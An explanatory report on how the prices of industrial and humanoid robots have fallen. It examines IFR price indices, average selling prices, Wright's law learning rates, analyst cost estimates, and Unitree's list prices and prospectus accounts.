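# The falling prices of industrial and humanoid robots

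## What a robot's price includes and how price falls are measured

Robots have become cheaper since 1990, and forecasters use the fall in price to estimate how soon machines will take over physical work. They reason that an employer buys a robot when it can do a job for less than a person, so each fall in price should make robots worth buying for more jobs. It is harder to say how much cheaper robots have become, because the published figures measure different things.

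They also cover different machines. Most of the long price series are for industrial robots, the mechanical arms that weld, paint, load and assemble in factories. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's association, is the main source of statistics on them. It defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable manipulator with at least three axes of motion, meant for industrial automation (Müller, 2025, *World Robotics 2025*). Factories had five million of these in use in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, released in September 2026. Humanoid robots, which have a human-like body, usually with two arms and two legs, have a short price history.

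The standard that the IFR follows does not count the end effector (the gripper or welding gun at the end of the arm) as part of the manipulator, so someone who buys only the arm must also buy a gripper before it can pick anything up. The standard also excludes teleoperated manipulators, which a person controls from a distance. Buyers of these machines have to keep paying an operator after they have bought the hardware.

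### From the parts to a working installation

A hypothetical robot maker spends $12,000 on the motors, gearboxes, sensors, computer and frame in each robot, which is the bill of materials. Factory labour and overheads add $4,000, so the maker records a unit cost of $16,000. It advertises the basic version on its website at a list price of $20,000. Most customers choose a more expensive version, so the average selling price, which is revenue divided by the number of robots sold, is $25,000. The $9,000 difference between the average selling price and the unit cost is gross profit, which still has to cover development and sales staff. The customer spends another $50,000 on tooling, software, safety equipment and engineering, which brings the installed system cost to $75,000.

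News stories may report any of these figures as what the robot "costs". A reader who compared last year's average selling price with this year's bill of materials would see a 52% fall for an unchanged robot. Price also doesn't always follow cost. A maker with patient investors can sell below its unit cost for a while to win customers, and a maker with few competitors can keep its price up as its costs fall.

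The proportions of the invented installation follow an IFR rule of thumb, reported in *Tracking the Rise of Robots* (Jurkat, Klump and Schneider, 2021), that the robot alone makes up roughly one third of the cost of the whole system. The IFR applies this rule to whole markets. Its *Executive Summary World Robotics 2016 Industrial Robots* (2016) valued the robots sold in 2015 at $11.1 billion and the systems built around them at about $35 billion. For 2018, its *Robot Investment Reaches Record 16.5 Billion USD* put the systems at approximately $50 billion. These totals are weak evidence for the rule, since the IFR calculated the 2015 total by multiplying the robots' value by about three, and the 2018 total has the same ratio. A fixed multiplier cannot show whether engineering has become cheaper along with the arm. One ratio also cannot fit every job. Müller notes that for simple tasks, easy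 programming may let the buyer do without a system integrator, the firm that builds a robot into a working installation.

If the robot is one third of the installed cost, as the rough rule has it, halving its price cuts the installed cost by a sixth. In the example, the robot's price falls from $25,000 to $12,500 and the installed cost from $75,000 to $62,500. The robot is then only a fifth of the total, so halving its price again cuts the total by a tenth. Even if the robot were free, the customer would still pay $50,000. A forecast that automation will cost half as much because robots do depends on an assumption, usually unstated, that the cost of everything else in the installation halves too. Some of those other costs may be falling. According to the IFR's September 2026 release, easier programming and system integration are reducing deployment costs and opening automation to new groups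 of customers. The price of the arm does not measure that separate trend. The rule also comes from industrial arms, and extending it to humanoids would take separate evidence.

A robot's annual cost also depends on how long it lasts. The IFR assumes a service life of 12 years when it estimates how many robots are in use, but Müller expects low-cost robots to last less than five. Leaving aside interest and repairs, a $25,000 robot that works for 12 years costs about $2,100 a year. A robot at half that price costs more, $2,500 a year, if it lasts five years.

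### Averages, indices and quality

The average selling price is the easiest figure to compute for a whole market. Dividing the IFR's $16.5 billion for 2018 by the 422,000 robots shipped that year gives about $39,000. Its weakness is that it can fall although no robot gets cheaper. Suppose that a market consists of two models, whose prices never change:

| | Large robots sold at $50,000 | Small robots sold at $20,000 | Average selling price |
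|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 80 | 20 | $44,000 |
| Year 2 | 30 | 70 | $29,000 |

The average price drops by 34% between the first year and the second, although neither model's price has changed. If the makers had raised both prices by a tenth, the average would still have fallen by more than a quarter. Something similar has happened in the real market. Jurkat and colleagues, citing the IFR, report that many of the robots sold in recent years are smaller and cheaper models, and that these pull the average down.

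The shift towards small robots is still informative. It would matter a great deal to a forecaster if makers now offer a $20,000 machine for jobs that once needed a $50,000 one, and rather less if electronics factories, which handle light parts, are buying more robots than car plants. Either change would lower the average price, so the average alone doesn't show which one occurred.

A price index avoids this problem by following the same or comparable models from year to year. The statistician sets each model's price at 100 in a base year, tracks how it changes, and averages the changes. In the example, both models stay at 100, so the index does too, whichever model buyers choose. The IFR built such indices for 1990 to 2005 from the list prices of defined models. However, an index based on list prices leaves out discounts, and one that follows established models can leave out a new model that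 does the same job at half the price. Exchange rates can distort either measure. If a Japanese maker holds its price in yen and the yen loses a fifth of its value against the dollar, the robot becomes a fifth cheaper in dollars without any change in how it is made.

A plain price index doesn't account for improvements in robots, while a quality-adjusted index counts better performance at the same price as a price fall. Suppose a model costs $50,000 in both the base year and a later year, but the later version carries more and repeats its movements more exactly. If a machine that good would have cost $62,500 in the base year, the adjusted index falls from 100 to 80, while the plain index stays at 100. The adjusted figure depends on the $62,500, which nobody paid, so statisticians have to estimate it from measurable traits such as payload, reach, speed and accuracy, and decide how much each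 is worth.

Whether the adjustment is appropriate depends on what the index is meant to measure. A workshop that was satisfied with the old accuracy saves nothing from the improvement and still pays $50,000. For a task that no robot could do in the base year, the improvement is what makes the robot useful. The unadjusted index is therefore closer to what an existing user pays to replace a machine, while the adjusted index is closer to the cost of a given level of ability.

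### Wright's law

To carry a price fall into the future, forecasters often use Wright's law, which ties cost to the number of units made. The investment firm ARK applies it to robots. The law says that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage, the learning rate, each time cumulative output doubles:

C(n) = C(1) × n^b, with b = log₂(1 − learning rate)

Here C(1) is the cost of the first unit and C(n) the cost of the nth. Doubling n multiplies the cost by 2^b, and the formula for b makes that factor equal to one minus the learning rate. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) has the same relation with the sign of the exponent reversed. At a learning rate of 20%, b is about −0.32. At 50% it is −1, which means that the thousandth unit costs a thousandth of the first. For a product whose first unit costs $100,000:

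| Cumulative output | Unit cost at a 20% learning rate | Unit cost at a 50% learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 | $80,000 | $50,000 |
| 4 | $64,000 | $25,000 |
| 16 | $40,960 | $6,250 |
| 1,024 | $10,737 | $98 |

After ten doublings, the two rates give final figures that differ by a factor of 110. Even using a rate of 25% instead of 20% roughly halves the final figure, to $5,631.

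Wright's law requires data on the cumulative output of a comparable product. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) note in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* that Theodore Wright's 1936 conjecture concerned a given model of airplane built by a given plant. Later studies extended it to whole industries, where the product may change over time. Suppose the 200 robots in the two-model example were the first ever sold. Cumulative output doubled from 100 to 200 while the average selling price fell by 34%, so a forecaster who fitted Wright's law to those numbers would report a learning rate of 34%, even though no learning had occurred.

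How quickly cumulative production doubles also depends on what counts as the product. A maker that has built 1,000 humanoids doubles its total after another 1,000, perhaps within months. Makers of industrial robots have produced at least the five million now in use, and another five million would take more than six years at 806,000 a year, the rate that the IFR forecasts for 2029. If humanoids are a new product, Wright's law implies steep and early price falls. But if their motors, gearboxes and sensors are largely parts that industry already makes in bulk, much of the learning has already happened, and the count of past production should start far higher.

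For many products, cost falls as cumulative output grows, but Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer give several reasons why this does not show that output brought the cost down. Lower prices attract buyers, which can raise output. Costs also fall for reasons unrelated to a maker's experience, such as a better chip from another industry. And if output grows steadily, the effect of experience is almost impossible to separate from the effect of time. Nordhaus argues in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* that, for such reasons, estimated learning rates will generally be too high.

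*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) compares Wright's law with a plain trend in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, using data on 51 products and technologies. The two are equivalent when cumulative output grows at a constant rate. For example, if cumulative output doubles every three years and cost falls by 20% per doubling, cost also falls by about 7% a year, and no amount of such data can show which description is true. Both give the same forecast if output keeps growing at its old pace. If output suddenly surges, the forecasts differ, because the surge itself lowers cost under Wright's law but has no effect on cost under the time trend.

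Testing whether costs fall because of production experience or simply over time requires a case in which output rose and fell for reasons other than price. The wartime study by Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer used American military production during the Second World War, when needs at the front largely set demand. Ford's output of the M-20 armoured car, for instance, peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the next spring, while the hours of labour per car kept falling. The study drew on 152 monthly series of labour productivity and on the costs of more than 500 products. It attributes the fall in costs about equally to experience and to a time trend that would have occurred anyway.

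This supports Wright's law, but with an effect about half as strong as the apparent learning rate implies. If the same split held for a robot with an apparent learning rate of 20%, an extra doubling of output would by itself cut the cost by about 11%. However, the split is an average over tanks, ships and aircraft, and the effect of experience varied considerably between products.

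## Trade statistics on industrial robot prices, 1990 to 2025

The best long record of prices for comparable robots covers 1990 to 2005. The IFR compiled it while working with the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which published the industry's statistics at the time. It shows that robot prices fell by almost half between 1990 and 2004, and by more than three quarters after adjusting for better performance. The figures for later years are inconsistent, and most either average all sales or cover a single country.

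### The price index for 1990 to 2005

According to Jurkat and colleagues, five multinational robot makers supplied the data. Each reported the list prices of two defined models every year, so ten models represented the world market. The makers also reported several of the robots' electronic and mechanical characteristics. The IFR used these to estimate what a robot with 2005 characteristics would have cost in each earlier year.

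For this estimate, the IFR divided the robot into three groups of parts. The control unit, usually a computer, made up 20% of the price, and the IFR took its price trend from the US producer price of computers. Arms, drives, sensors and other mechanical parts that improved over time made up 40%. The IFR measured their improvement by repeat accuracy and the combined speed of the six axes, each weighted 0.3, and by payload and reach, each weighted 0.2. It assumed that cost rises in proportion to performance, so a 50% increase in payload alone raised the hypothetical price by 4% (50% × 0.2 × 40%). The remaining 40% was casings and steel structures, which the IFR treated as unchanging.

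It ran one survey for 1990 to 1999 and another for 2001 to 2005, and linked the results. Then it gave up the index, because of the effort and because of compliance issues. The results at fixed exchange rates, with 1990 as 100, were:

| | Not adjusted for quality | Adjusted for quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 100 | 100 |
| 1993 | 73.8 | 53.8 |
| 1996 | 66.3 | 40.5 |
| 2000 | 57.1 | 26.8 |
| 2004 | 54.4 | 23.1 |
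| 2005 | 53.5 | 22.1 |

Between 1990 and 2004 the plain index fell by about 4% a year and the adjusted one by about 10%. Neither rate was steady. The plain index fell by almost 10% a year until 1993, by less than 4% a year from then until 2000, and by little more than 1% a year after that. UNECE's *Worldwide investment in industrial robots up 17% in 2004* (2005) attributes the slowdown to the spread of robots beyond the car industry, to customers who needed bespoke solutions. Extending the average rate beyond 2004 would therefore have projected a faster decline than that of the most recent years.

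### Inflation, exchange rates and wages

The trade-journal article *Robot investments surge to record levels* (2005) gives the 46% fall in "constant 1990 US$". Here that phrase almost certainly means that the statisticians converted every year's prices into dollars at 1990 exchange rates, without the correction for inflation that economists normally mean by it. UNECE labelled its chart of the index "based on 1990 $ conversion rate" and wrote that "nominal prices stopped falling" after 2000.

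The article's comparison with wages also suggests that its robot prices are not adjusted for inflation. With 1990 as 100, the article puts robot prices relative to labour compensation at 27 in 2004, or 11 after adjusting for quality. The 27 is the 2004 price index of 54 divided by two, since compensation per employee in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, rose by over 100% between 1990 and 2004. Pay that doubles in 14 years has not been adjusted for inflation, and dividing an inflation-adjusted price by it would count inflation twice.

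The real fall was therefore larger than 46%. US consumer prices rose by about 45% over those years, and adjusting for that would lower the plain index to about 38, a fall of nearly 7% a year. This is only a rough guide, since most robot makers were in Europe and Japan, where inflation differed.

The comparison with wages also depends on whose wages are used. *2001 was a record year for robot investment in Europe* (2003) compared a robot price index of 56 with an index of American business-sector compensation, which had risen to 152, giving a relative price of 37 for 2001. Robots seem to have become 27% cheaper relative to labour over the next three years, but the 2004 figure uses OECD pay. If it had used American pay, and that pay had kept growing at the same rate, it would have been about 32, so half of the apparent drop comes from the switch to OECD pay.

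Fixed exchange rates are useful for following the makers' own pricing, but customers pay at the current rate. Jurkat and colleagues' index for the United States at current rates rose by 36% between 2001 and 2004, as the dollar lost value against the euro and the yen. The fixed-rate index fell by 5% over the same period.

### How far to trust the quality adjustment

By 2004 the quality adjustment had a larger effect than the price fall itself, dividing the plain index of 54.4 by about 2.35 to reach 23.1. The weights allow a rough breakdown of the 2.35. The casings contribute 0.4, since the IFR assumed no change in them. If payload, accuracy, speed and reach doubled on average, the contribution of the other mechanical parts would rise from 0.4 to 0.8. The control unit's contribution would then have to rise from 0.2 to 1.15, and this increase would account for about 70% of the quality adjustment.

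If so, the assumption that cost rises in proportion to performance matters less than it might seem. If the mechanical improvements had added nothing to the cost, the adjusted index for 2004 would be 28 instead of 23. With no credit for the better control unit, it would be 39. Much of the 10% annual fall therefore reflects the falling price of computing, and a controller six times as powerful does not enable a robot to weld six times as many seams.

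Still, it is doubtful that price rises in strict proportion to performance. A robot with twice the payload needs stronger motors and a heavier frame but not a second controller, so it may cost less than twice as much. Extra accuracy may cost more than in proportion, and it is unclear how to count it. *Robot investments surge to record levels* reports that accuracy improved by close to 70%. If that means the positioning error shrank from, say, 0.10 mm to 0.03 mm, the IFR could have counted it as a 70% gain, adding 8% to the hypothetical price, or as a 3.3-fold gain in precision, adding 28%. For some machines the hypothetical price has no meaning, because nobody could have built them in 1990. The 2003 article qualifies its comparison of the two years with the words "if it had been possible to produce such a robot".

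The adjustment also leaves out reliability, which is not among the four characteristics. The average time between failures improved by over 200%, according to the 2005 article. A factory that loses production whenever a robot stops would value that improvement highly.

The published tables also look inconsistent for the mid-1990s. Quality does not depend on the currency, so the ratio of the quality-adjusted index to the plain index should be about the same at fixed and current exchange rates. In the tables that Jurkat and colleagues reproduce, the ratio for 1995 is 0.64 at fixed rates but 0.76 at current rates. The ratio at current rates also rises between 1993 and 1995, which would imply that robots got worse. By 2005 the ratio is 0.41 in both tables, so the total adjustment over 15 years looks more reliable than its path through the mid-1990s.

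### Average selling prices by country

For the years after 2005, the main evidence is the average selling price, which Jurkat and colleagues calculated from the IFR's figures for sales in each country. In current dollars:

| | 1990 | 2001 | 2007 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | $99,000 | $47,000 | $64,000 | $50,000 |
| North America | $112,000 | $82,000 | $66,000 | $53,000 |
| China | – | – | $51,000 | $32,000 |
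| South Korea | – | $23,000 | $33,000 | $22,000 |

The average price roughly halved over 29 years in both Germany and North America, a fall of about 2.5% a year. Germany's entire fall came before 2001, while the North American price fell by a larger percentage after 2001 than before. In Italy the average rose from $103,000 in 1990 to $173,000 in 2008, when the series ends.

Exchange rates explain part of the German pattern. A euro was worth about $0.90 in 2001 and $1.12 in 2019, so the German average, which rose by 7% in dollars, fell by about 15% in euros. Inflation matters more over the whole period. US consumer prices nearly doubled between 1990 and 2019, so the 2019 North American average of $53,000 was worth about $27,000 in 1990 dollars. After adjusting for inflation, the price had fallen by about three quarters.

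Germany's average rose from $62,000 in 2016 to $79,000 in 2017, then fell back to $50,000 by 2019. Swings this large probably reflect changes in which robots German factories bought, or in how the trade association counted them, more than changes in the price of any given model. South Korea's figures are low partly because, as UNECE noted in 2005, its statistics covered all kinds of industrial robots, including simpler machines that other countries left out. China's averages use the IFR's own estimates of sales, while those for the other countries use sales reported by national associations.

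The growing share of small robots has pulled the average price down in recent years, but before 2005 changes in the mix of models seem to have slowed its fall. Between 1990 and 2005 the average price in Germany fell by 36%, while the index of defined models for Germany, also at current exchange rates, fell by 55%. The average also fell by less than the index in North America, France, Italy and Britain. Customers may have been moving to larger or better-equipped robots, or the ten models in the index may have fallen in price faster than the rest. If the mix is the reason, the averages understate the price fall before 2005 and overstate it in later years.

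### From 2015 to 2025

In January 2026, the IFR's *Press Releases* put the world market for industrial robots at a record $16.7 billion. No year is given for the figure, but it must be for 2024, because Müller's *World Robotics 2025*, the latest edition at the time, has a section on market values from 2019 to 2024, and the IFR didn't release its 2025 data until September 2026. Müller counts 542,076 robots installed in 2024, which makes the average price about $30,800.

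By the same reasoning, the $16.5 billion in IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2025* is for 2023, when factories installed 541,302 robots at an average of about $30,500. The average price therefore barely changed between 2023 and 2024, but it fell by about 4% a year from 2015 to 2024. The IFR reported $11.1 billion for 2015, or about $44,000 for each of the roughly 250,000 robots in Müller's regional totals for that year. The average was about $39,000 in 2018. Forecasts of robot prices for 2025, such as ARK's, should be compared with a baseline of about $31,000.

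That figure is partly an estimate. The IFR calculates average prices for China, the United States, Japan, Germany and South Korea, and uses them to estimate the value of the world market. These countries bought 80% of the robots installed in 2024, so the IFR extrapolates to only the remaining 20%. But in the earlier data, it also had to estimate sales in China, by far the largest buyer of the five.

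China's growing share of installations can lower the world average price even if prices stay the same everywhere. Installations worldwide grew by 11% in 2025 to more than 600,000 robots, 354,000 of them in China, according to the IFR. China's share rose from 54% to 59%. If robots cost $32,000 on average in China and $50,000 elsewhere, roughly as in 2019, that shift alone would lower the world average by $900, or about 2%.

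Official statistics, by contrast, show the yen price of Japanese robots rising in recent years. The Bank of Japan publishes a producer price index for robots, which CEIC's *Japan Producer Price Index* reproduces from 2020 onwards. With 2020 as 100, the index stood at 108.7 in November 2025, close to its highest level, while the index for production machinery as a whole had reached 117.1. The yen also weakened, from about 107 to the dollar in 2020 to about 155 in November 2025, so an American who paid the Japanese price in yen would have spent about a quarter fewer dollars. Japanese exporters can, however, set separate prices abroad and keep the difference as profit.

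The Japanese index covers established makers in a mature market, and new low-cost suppliers could be lowering prices elsewhere. Müller expects low-cost robots to attract European customers who have used few or no robots. In China, the average price fell by 38% between 2007 and 2019, and domestic makers now sell more robots than foreign ones. They installed 195,000 in 2025, 15% more than in 2024. But their share of the Chinese market fell from 57% to 55% because foreign suppliers' sales grew by about a quarter. Foreign brands have evidently found ways to compete, perhaps by cutting prices, though that cannot be confirmed from market shares.

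A trade dispute in South Korea is more direct evidence of price competition. After the Korean maker HD Hyundai Robotics complained, the country's trade commission investigated whether Japanese and Chinese suppliers were dumping robots, which usually means selling them abroad for less than at home or below cost. In a preliminary decision in September 2025, the commission backed duties of 21% to 44% on robots with at least four axes, as Punjab News Express' *S. Korea proposes anti-dumping tariffs on industrial robots from China, Japan* (2025) reported. South Korea imposed definitive duties in May 2026, at about 16% to 20% on imports from China, according to Global Trade Alert's *Republic of Korea*.

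The case provides little evidence about China's own robot brands, because the suppliers investigated on the Chinese side were Kuka, ABB and Kawasaki, whose brands come from Germany, Switzerland and Japan. It suggests that some prices in South Korea were low because sellers accepted thinner margins there. Such price cuts can end even if robots cost the same to make, and the duties may already have reversed some of them. If the seller passes on the full duty, an arm from China worth $25,000 at the border now costs a Korean factory between $29,000 and $30,000.

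## Cost estimates, list prices and company accounts for humanoid robots

Humanoid robots have not been on sale long enough for a price index like the one the IFR kept for industrial arms. The evidence comes from analysts' estimates of build costs, makers' list prices and a few company accounts, and the figures differ widely. Bank of America's analysts put the cost of a humanoid's parts at $35,000 in 2025. That year the Chinese company Unitree, one of the two largest makers, recorded a cost of about $8,500 for each humanoid it sold.

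### Analysts' estimates

In a widely quoted estimate, the bank Goldman Sachs put the cost of making a humanoid robot at $30,000 for a low specification and $150,000 for a high one (Du and Isayama, 2024, *Humanoid Robot*). Its range for the year before was $50,000 to $250,000, so costs had fallen by about 40%, while its analysts had expected a fall of 15–20% a year.

They attribute the drop mainly to the supply of parts. Makers had built laboratory prototypes from the best parts available, but could now choose cheaper ones from more suppliers. Designs and production methods had also improved. For instance, manufacturers of one kind of screw had switched from shaping it with electric sparks to cutting it mechanically, which cost much less.

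A new way of cutting a screw makes the same part cheaper, but replacing the best part with an ordinary one may result in a different robot. Neither change is an example of Wright's law, under which costs fall as cumulative production grows, because hardly anyone was producing humanoids yet (Unitree sold five in 2023).

Goldman's range of $30,000 to $150,000 mostly reflects differences between humanoids, and it can change when analysts consider different machines. Both ends of the range fell by exactly 40%, which suggests that the analysts applied one judgement to the whole range instead of pricing a cheap and an expensive robot separately. They also call the $150,000 figure a bill of materials in one place and a manufacturing cost in another.

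Du and Isayama raised their forecasts based on the estimate. They increased their forecast of shipments in 2035 fourfold, to 1.4 million robots, and their forecast of the market from $6 billion to $38 billion. The new forecasts imply about $27,000 per robot. They expected factory use to become economically viable between 2024 and 2027, a year sooner than before, and consumer use between 2028 and 2031, two to four years sooner. These are the dates when they expected the falling cost of a robot to equal the value of its work, assuming a robot is twice as efficient as a human worker.

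Cheaper parts were only one reason for the higher forecast. Progress in AI had surprised the analysts most, and they now counted low- and mid-specification robots as well as high-specification ones. Goldman Sachs' summary, *The global market for humanoid robots could reach $38 billion by 2035* (2024), adds that a mass-produced, general-purpose humanoid had not yet been proven viable.

Bank of America expected its $35,000 cost estimate to fall to between $13,000 and $17,000 by 2030–2035. That is a decline of about 13% a year if the cost reaches $17,000 in 2030, or 9% a year if it reaches $13,000 in 2035. Even though the bank was optimistic, it did not expect another annual fall like the one Goldman described. The $35,000 estimate is close to the bottom of Goldman's range, but the two banks priced different robots, so the difference between their figures does not measure a fall in price.

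### Unitree's list prices

Unitree's advertised prices are behind many of the news stories about cheap humanoids. Its first humanoid, the H1, cost roughly $90,000, according to Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki (2026), in *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. The G1 followed at $16,000 and the R1 at $5,900, a price that DIGITIMES credits with pushing humanoids towards the price of consumer electronics. From the H1 to the R1, the price of Unitree's cheapest humanoid fell by 93% in two years. The robots also shrank:

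| | H1 | G1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | August 2023 | May 2024 | July 2025 |
| Entry price at launch | about $90,000 | $16,000 | $5,900 |
| Height | about 180 cm | about 130 cm | about 120 cm |
| Weight | about 47 kg | about 35 kg | about 25 kg |
| Joints in the basic version | 19 | 23 | 26 |

The G1 runs for about two hours on a charge and the R1 for about one. The basic G1 can carry about 2 kg per arm, and neither it nor the basic R1 has working fingers. A warehouse that needs a robot to lift a box onto a shelf at head height could not save 93% by using an R1 instead of an H1, because the R1 could not do the job.

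Unitree later advertised an R1 for $4,900, but this is the R1 Air, which has 20 joints. Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026) reported in June that the company had cut the R1's starting price in China from 39,900 yuan to 29,900. Three months earlier, Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* (2026) had listed the R1 Air at 29,900. The new starting price may therefore be for the Air, or Unitree may have cut the standard R1 to the same price.

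The basic G1 allows a fairer comparison. It went on sale in China at 99,000 yuan in 2024. *宇树科技IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发* (Zheng, 2026), a report on a presentation to investors, put its price at 85,000 yuan in August 2026. That is a fall of 14% in about two years.

Few laboratories buy the basic G1, because they need a version they can program. Knuhtsen and colleagues put the price researchers paid at $30,000 to $50,000, two to three times the entry price. They also found that Unitree's price before tax had recently fallen from over $50,000 to $27,300 within 12 to 18 months, and that some deals were well under $20,000. The price buyers actually paid for a G1 may therefore have fallen by almost half while the advertised entry price barely moved, although differences in equipment could account for some of the fall.

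### Prices and costs in Unitree's accounts

When Unitree applied to sell shares on the Shanghai exchange, it had to publish its sales, revenue and costs. The first three rows below come from the May 2026 version of its prospectus, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书*, and the last two follow from those three.

| Humanoid robots | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots sold | 5 | 412 | 5,215 |
| Average selling price (yuan) | 593,400 | 260,400 | 166,400 |
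| Gross margin | 87.67% | 69.26% | 63.18% |
| Unit cost (yuan) | 73,200 | 80,100 | 61,300 |
| Gross profit per robot (yuan) | 520,200 | 180,400 | 105,100 |

Gross margin is gross profit as a share of revenue, so the unit cost in 2025 was the other 36.82% of the average price, or 61,300 yuan. Dividing the total cost of 319.6 million yuan by the 5,215 humanoids sold gives the same figure. Older reports, including Gasgoo's, give 410 robots at 260,700 yuan for 2024, but those figures come from a draft that Unitree later revised.

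Between 2023 and 2025, the average price of Unitree's humanoid robots fell by 72%, while the cost of making each one fell by only 16%. The price fell by 427,000 yuan and the cost by 12,000 yuan, so about 97% of the price drop came from lower gross profit per robot.

However, the 2023 figures cover only five robots, sold when buyers had few alternatives, and Unitree warns that their price and margin are not comparable with those of later years. The unit cost for 2023 also looks oddly low. All five robots were full-size H1s, yet they apparently cost less to make than the average humanoid in 2024, when Unitree was also selling the smaller, cheaper G1. Unitree may have recorded some of the cost of its first robots as development spending.

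The change from 2024 to 2025 is better evidence. The average price fell by 36% and the unit cost by 23%. Lower costs accounted for 19,000 yuan of the 94,000 yuan price cut, and lower gross profit accounted for the other four fifths. Unitree says it lowered its prices in 2025 because more competitors had entered the market.

Even the 23% overstates how much cheaper it became to build a given robot, because the mix of models changed. The G1 became the main product, and Unitree introduced the R1 in the second half of 2025. The R1 sells for 39,900 yuan, or about 35,000 without value-added tax. Unless Unitree sells it at a loss, it must cost less than half as much to make as the average humanoid of 2024, so each R1 sold lowers the average cost. The prospectus does not break down sales by model, so the size of this effect is unknown.

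The accounts also confirm that most revenue comes from the better-equipped robots. A basic G1 sells for 85,000 yuan, or about 75,000 without tax, which is less than half the average selling price in 2025. The average understates what many final customers paid, because distributors accounted for 38% of Unitree's revenue that year and add their own margin.

Unitree's unit cost is less than a third of the bottom of Goldman's range, but other makers sell much more expensive machines, so the gap doesn't prove that the banks overestimated. The prospectus reproduces figures for UBTech, a Chinese competitor that sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025 and earned 41.1% of its 2 billion yuan in revenue from humanoids. That is about 760,000 yuan, or $106,000, per robot, although the revenue may include other products and services. If UBTech's overall gross margin of 38% also applied to its humanoids,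 each cost about $66,000 to supply, nearly eight times as much as the average Unitree. Goldman's range may have been reasonable for full-size industrial humanoids and far too high for small ones.

With a gross margin of 63%, Unitree could in theory cut its prices by more than half and still cover its production costs, but the margin also has to pay for development. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue rose by nearly 70% to 665 million yuan, according to TechNode's *Unitree’s first post-IPO report shows quarterly revenue growth of nearly 70%* (2026). But net profit fell by more than 17% because spending on research and development grew by 250%, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%, R&D Expenses Surge 250%* (2026).

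### Actuators and heat

SemiAnalysis has published a more detailed estimate for the G1, which puts its bill of materials at $8,976. Knuhtsen and colleagues examined the robot's design, spoke to manufacturers of each component and checked the prices with buyers and sellers.

Unitree's accounts support this figure fairly well. Materials made up 82% of the company's production costs in 2025, which would be about $7,000 for the average humanoid. The estimate is almost 30% higher, but the average includes the cheaper R1. However, the 67% gross margin that Knuhtsen and colleagues calculate for the G1 leaves out labour and overheads. Adding these in the company's usual proportions raises the cost to about $11,000 and lowers the margin to 60%.

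Actuators, the powered joints, make up 50–70% of a humanoid's bill of materials. A typical industrial arm has six joints and a basic G1 has 23, each with its own motor, gearbox, sensor and electronics. If that share holds for the G1, its actuators cost $4,500 to $6,300 in total, or roughly $200 to $270 each.

Unitree keeps costs low through its choice of gearbox. A gearbox multiplies the motor's turning force by its gear ratio. Ignoring friction, a joint that needs 60 newton-metres requires 0.6 from the motor at a ratio of 100:1, but 6 at 10:1. Many humanoid makers choose high ratios and small motors. Their usual gearbox, the strain-wave gear, contains a thin metal part that flexes as it turns, and making one takes about 13 steps, including hours of heat treatment. Unitree uses ratios below 20:1 and larger motors. Many suppliers can cut these gears on ordinary machines, and Knuhtsen and colleagues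 estimate that the resulting actuators are up to 80% cheaper.

Tesla has used planetary roller screws, a more expensive option, in some joints of its humanoid, Optimus. Du and Isayama reported that each screw took an hour or more to make, on grinding machines that Chinese suppliers had to buy mostly from Japan and Europe.

Unitree also designs its own motors, gearboxes, laser scanners and depth cameras. Its motors can cost as little as 30–40% of the price of Western equivalents. The company's founder, Wang Xingxing, says in Zheng's report that larger orders have strengthened its position with suppliers.

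The disadvantage of a low gear ratio is heat. A motor's torque rises in proportion to its current, but the heat in its windings rises with the square of the current. Ten times the torque from the same motor would produce a hundred times the heat. A larger motor reduces the heating but doesn't eliminate it. Early G1s could hold 2–3 kg with bent arms for two or three minutes, then needed about half an hour to recover and perhaps an hour before they could resume real work.

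Unitree has since reshaped the magnets, packed more copper into the windings and added a fan near the hips. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, a G1 can now carry 5 kg with bent arms for 10 to 15 minutes and then needs 5 to 10 minutes to cool. They had no endurance test results, so the durability of the joints is still uncertain.

If the figures are right, the G1 has improved greatly while its price has fallen, and a quality-adjusted price index would fall by much more than the 14% drop in the entry price. The improvement is essential for carrying boxes, because a robot that has to stop for an hour after three minutes of lifting could not do that work usefully at any price.

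### Learning from four-legged robots

The best evidence that Unitree's costs fall with experience comes from its four-legged robots, which it has sold for longer and in larger numbers than its humanoids. Knuhtsen and colleagues trace the list prices of these robots from $45,000 for the Laikago in 2018 to $15,000 for the A1 in 2020 and $2,700 for the cheapest Go1 in 2021. The Go2 now starts at $1,600 to $2,800. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe this as a fall of 94–96%, but the Laikago was a research machine and the cheapest Go1 was a consumer product. The research version of the Go1 cost up to $8,500, so the price for a university laboratory fell by closer to 81%. Almost all of the decline had happened by 2021.

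The accounts are more convincing. Dividing costs by sales in the same way as for the humanoids gives:

| Four-legged robots | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots sold | 3,121 | 7,136 | 23,037 |
| Average selling price (yuan) | 38,300 | 32,300 | 30,300 |
| Unit cost (yuan) | 21,500 | 15,600 | 13,100 |

Here the cost fell by 39% in two years and the price by only 21%, so Unitree's margin grew. Gasgoo reports sales of 2,403 units for 2022. Counting from that year, cumulative sales rose from about 5,500 at the end of 2023 to 35,700 at the end of 2025, or 2.7 doublings. Together with the 39% fall in cost, this implies a learning rate of about 17%. If Unitree had sold another 3,000 units before 2022, the rate would be about 20%. Some of the decline again reflects a change in product mix, since the cheap Go2 gained share in 2024.

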